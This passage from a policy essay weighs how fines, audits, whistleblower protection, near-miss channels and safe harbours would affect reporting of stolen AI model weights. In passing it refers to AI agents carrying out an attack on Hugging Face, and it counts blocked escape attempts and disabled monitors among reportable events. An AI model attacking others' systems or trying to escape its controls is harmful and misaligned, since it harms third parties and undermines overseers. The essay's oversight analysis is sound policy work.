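| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $120 million | Under 0.1% |

For a provider with turnover below €500 million, the EU's maximum is €15 million, or an expected €3 million.

The state fines are much smaller than what a large company can lose on the stock market. Amir, Levi and Livne's estimates imply that a developer worth $100 billion would lose $700 million by disclosing an attack and $3.6 billion if a hidden one came out, so it would lose less on average by staying silent if the chance of discovery were below 19.4%. A $1 million fine would lower that threshold by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while a $600 million fine would lower it to 16.7%. These estimates concern public disclosure, however, and a confidential report to a state office should cost the developer far less, which is a good reason to keep the first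 report confidential.

Other penalties can be larger. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states over the breach it had hidden. Its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, was sentenced to three years' probation. An executive who might go to prison will weigh the risks differently from a shareholder.

The thief can also make a hidden breach more likely to be discovered, because the thief may report it. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had not disclosed the attack. When a developer hides a theft, the thief can also demand payment for keeping it secret.

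### Noticing more thefts

Fines cannot make a company report a theft it hasn't noticed. In the earlier example of 40 thefts, raising detection from 50% to 75% would raise the number of reports from six to nine, a larger increase than perfect compliance would produce.

Detailed logs can help organizations detect breaches. The State Department noticed the 2023 theft of officials' email because it paid Microsoft for more detailed logs and had written its own alert to search them. Microsoft later gave customers on cheaper plans access to more of those logs.

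The federal practices of October 2026 recommend, but do not require, sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. National Law Review notes that they single out the copying of model weights as a concern. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and fines them for breaking their own framework, which gives them a reason to promise little. A binding minimum would remove that reason. It could require records of access and traffic for every server that holds weights, limits on outgoing data, and regular tests of the alarms.

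The tests matter because a company can own the right equipment and still miss an intrusion. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but an expired certificate had disabled the inspection for many months. When staff renewed the certificate in July 2017, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once, but the intruders had already been inside for 76 days.

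Other parties can detect some of the breaches that developers miss. Wei and Heim report that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives most reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals through one system, but that at least ten others contribute. Employees of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. Pesticide reporting draws on poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and farm workers, who may see an illness that the manufacturer never hears about.

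For model weights, the equivalents are cloud hosts, evaluators, model-sharing sites and independent researchers. In the example, if they noticed a quarter of the 20 thefts that developers missed and told the developers, the count would rise from 6 to 7.5. Contracts that require cloud hosts and evaluators to notify the developer would be enough in most cases, provided the developer's legal deadline for reporting ran from when it received a credible warning. Researchers have no contract with the developer, so they need a published address to write to and an assurance that the developer won't sue them for good-faith research. National Law Review lists inbound reporting channels among the federal recommendations.

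### What auditors can find

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor can improve the judgement and reporting steps by reviewing the incidents that a company decided not to report. Audits also raise the chance that an unreported breach is discovered. If they raised it from 20% to 50%, the expected cost of California's $1 million fine would rise from $200,000 to $500,000, which is at least the assumed cost of reporting.

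How the auditor chooses incidents strongly affects the chance of finding one that should have been reported. If a developer closed 300 security incidents in a year without reporting them, and should have reported three, an auditor who reads 30 at random has only a 27% chance of seeing any of the three. It would be better to read every incident that involved model weights, a disabled monitor or an outside system, and to sample the rest.

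Audits are weaker at finding breaches that nobody recorded. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report covered 1,921 cases of workplace fraud, of which tips uncovered 43% and external audits 3%. Fraud differs from the theft of model weights, but an auditor at an AI developer will also depend largely on records that the company kept. The auditor may also depend on the company for future work, so a regulator should at least approve the choice of auditor.

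### Protecting employees who speak up

More than half of the tips in the fraud study came from employees. In the example of 40 thefts, companies detected 20 and reported six, leaving 14 unreported thefts that somebody inside a company knew about. If employees reported one in seven of those to the authorities, the government would learn of two more thefts, as many as perfect compliance would add.

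SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The second ground could cover a theft of weights that the company does not have to report because it has hurt nobody. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

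Contractors and many ordinary engineers fall outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law, but a company that stays silent about a theft outside SB 53's definition may not have broken any law. A simple improvement would be to protect anyone working for the developer, including contractors, who in good faith reports unauthorised copying of weights.

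Paying whistleblowers might also help. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000, which is little to someone risking a career and a large shareholding. Protection from retaliation and access to a lawyer probably matter more. In Europe, the AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

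### Mandatory and voluntary reporting elsewhere

Other industries have measured what share of events reaches the official record.

| Events | Is reporting compulsory? | Estimated share recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft | Mostly not | 91% |
| Work injuries and illnesses in Michigan, 1999–2001 | Yes, for most employers | 32–39% |
| Harm to Medicare patients, in hospitals' internal systems | Hospitals must track it | 14% |
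| Harm to Medicare patients, in state systems | Yes, in many states, for listed events | About 1% |

The wildlife figure comes from a study that Wei and Heim cite, and the hospital figures come from two 2012 reports by the health department's inspector general. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) compared several sources of records in Michigan and found that the national survey had missed 61% of injuries and illnesses, or up to 68% after including an estimate of cases that no source had recorded.

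The hospital reports also show where reporting failed. Staff did not recognise about 62% of all the harmful events as reportable, and they did not report another 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind. Only about 12% of the harmful events met a state's definition of a reportable event, and hospitals reported roughly one in twelve of those. Higher fines alone would not have changed the narrow definitions or cleared up staff's confusion about what to report.

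The table compares events that differ in how easy they are to notice and report, so it doesn't show that voluntary systems work better. A bird strike often leaves a carcass or a dent, several people may notice it, and nobody blames the pilot. A medical error is harder to recognise and can end in a lawsuit. Weight theft is more like a medical error, so a voluntary system would probably have a low reporting rate. The Hive victims are a more realistic comparison, and about 20% of them went to the police. Reporting confirmed thefts should therefore be a legal duty, with a definition simple enough for an engineer to recognise a reportable event.

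### A channel for near misses

A legal duty to report is less suitable for near misses, and aviation has the best-known alternative. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

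The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names from the reports before anyone else sees them. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence for a violation if it was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports. NASA warns against using them to measure how often problems occur, since people choose whether to report.

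Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and technicians. A similar arrangement for AI could have separate forms for security staff, researchers who run agents, and outside evaluators, because each group sees different failures.

The aviation system's anonymity and separation from enforcement would be hard to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an expert could probably identify one from a description of its cluster. The federal practices direct voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA, which don't regulate AI but belong to a government whose AI task force wants to police the industry. Jay Clayton told an interviewer in October that the public wants to know the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk.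 A developer may reasonably doubt that a near miss reported to one office will stay there. A written rule against passing the reporter's identity to enforcement agencies, except for crimes and imminent danger, would help more than general assurances of trust.

### Safe harbours

Fear of legal consequences affects mandatory reports too. In a brief on Gold Eagle, a federal programme in which AI developers and other companies share software vulnerabilities, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues for protection because companies will hesitate to share if doing so creates liability, antitrust problems or damage to their reputations. A note from the AI Incident Database explains that a company's incident records create a liability risk because they list harms, and someone suing for damages must establish a harm.

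A safe harbour can protect the act of reporting, the report itself, or the conduct that the report reveals, and existing schemes differ in which of these they protect.

| Scheme | What it protects | Against whom | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Monitoring networks and sharing technical signs of an attack | Private lawsuits, antitrust claims, regulators using the shared data | The security failure |
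| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | The report and drafts written for it | Courts admitting it as evidence, regulators relying on it alone | The same facts, if found another way |
| NASA's aviation system | The pilot's inadvertent violation | FAA penalties | Accidents, crimes and private lawsuits |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audit policy | Some or all of the penalty for the violation's seriousness | The EPA | Money saved by the violation, serious harm and repeat offences |

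The 2015 law's future is uncertain. It lapsed in 2025, and a funding package revived it until September 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, gives the expiry date as December, which implies another short extension. SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan* argues that losing the law's protections would put defenders at a serious disadvantage.

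Legal protection does not guarantee that companies will share much. The law was in force throughout, yet the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated sharing system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who reported the drop in 2024, found that it happened largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing.

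The main objection to safe harbours is that they excuse negligence. Chris Inglis, then the US National Cyber Director, said in 2021 that partnership with government should not give immunity to companies that fail to take proper measures: "if you've not performed well in this space, there will be consequences" (Route Fifty, *National Cyber Director*, 2021). *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) goes much further, arguing that courts should treat advanced AI like dynamite blasting and make whoever tests or runs a model pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. That would give developers a strong reason to prevent incidents, but it would also make it more expensive to admit them.

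The objection is strongest against rules that protect a developer's conduct as well as its report. If Larkfield, the fictional developer whose weights were stolen through an unmonitored backup server, could report the theft and owe nothing, it would have saved money by neglecting the server. Protecting only the report avoids this, because a plaintiff who could not use the report in court could still demand Larkfield's logs and question its engineers.

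An Illinois bill, SB 3444, shows how a safe harbour can reward developers for publishing safety documents rather than for reporting breaches. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would limit developers' liability for catastrophes if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. As described, a developer could meet the publication condition without disclosing a breach.

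### The federal offer of liability relief

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force threatened developers that reported late. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, described plans to enforce existing law through the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Legal experts doubted that product-liability and anti-hacking laws would apply well to AI models.

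In November the emphasis changed, but accounts differ on who would benefit.

| Account | Who would get relief | What the Force did |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, carried by CNA | Critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies | Discussed options for letting them report without fear of legal consequences |
| Geller | Companies whose defences an AI-driven attack overwhelms | Encouraged agencies not to take enforcement action |
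| Bloomberg, relayed by Shorouk News | AI companies | Urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, perhaps longer |

Reuters relied on a statement from an administration spokesperson. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes the task force's argument that the risk has changed for organisations that recently had "reasonable protections in place". The Bloomberg account, reported in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, comes from an unnamed official, who said outdated enforcement standards might deter companies from sharing important information.

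The differences affect who is covered. Hugging Face would qualify under Geller's description, as would a developer whose weights were stolen in an AI-driven attack. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, would qualify only under the broader version in the Bloomberg account. It is also unclear whether a company would have to report promptly to get the relief. If not, agencies would give up penalties and get no reports in return.

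Even the broadest version would leave most of a developer's legal exposure in place. A recommendation to federal agencies does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not stop California's case against OpenAI. A developer should not count on relief until an agency publishes its own policy with conditions and dates.

### Making it worthwhile to look

Reducing penalties for developers that report breaches can encourage reporting without waiving the penalties entirely, if the reduction is large enough. In the example below, a developer's poor security would bring $10 million in penalties if it came to light. The developer has a 60% chance of facing those penalties if it reports the breach and a 20% chance if it stays silent. Reporting costs $500,000, and the fine for hiding a known breach is $1 million.

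| Choice | No safe harbour | 75% reduction for reporting | Full waiver for breaches the developer's own search finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the breach and report it | $6.5 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Find it and hide it | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Never look | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

Without a safe harbour, reporting a breach is the developer's most expensive choice, and not looking for one is the cheapest. The duty to report starts only when the developer knows of a breach, so a developer that never finds it can't be fined for hiding it. The 75% reduction makes reporting cheaper than hiding, but the developer still gains nothing by paying to search. Only the full waiver makes searching worthwhile.

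The EPA's audit policy works in much the same way. If a company discloses a violation within 21 days of finding it and corrects it, the EPA waives all of the seriousness-based penalty if the company found the violation through a systematic search, and 75% of it if not. The company may still have to repay what it saved by breaking the rule, which partly answers the objection about negligence. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations went on to improve their compliance, though companies that volunteer may already be more conscientious.

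A rule could also require developers to search their access and traffic records for signs of a breach every quarter, and treat a missed search as a violation whether or not a breach had occurred. An auditor can check whether a search took place much more easily than whether a company honestly failed to notice a theft.

Very high fines for missed reports create the opposite problem of too many reports. American banks must report suspicious transactions and face penalties for missing one, but rarely for reporting too many. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of a bank's reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how excessive fines can make reports less informative, because banks stop separating the serious cases from the rest.

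Industry makes a similar complaint about CIRCIA, whose proposed rule CISA estimated would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports by 2033. Computer Weekly's *US trade body calls on Washington to cut cyber red tape* describes a technology trade group's objection that the law's scope creates too much paperwork. At a town hall in June 2026, speakers from health care, car manufacturing and other sectors objected to overlapping duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026).

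There are few frontier developers, so even a broad rule would produce far fewer reports than the millions that banks file. The risk of over-reporting comes mainly from access mistakes and blocked escape attempts, which could number in the thousands. If developers reported these as quarterly counts, and the largest fines were kept for companies that knowingly hide a copied model or a disabled monitor, developers would have little reason to report every trivial event as a precaution.
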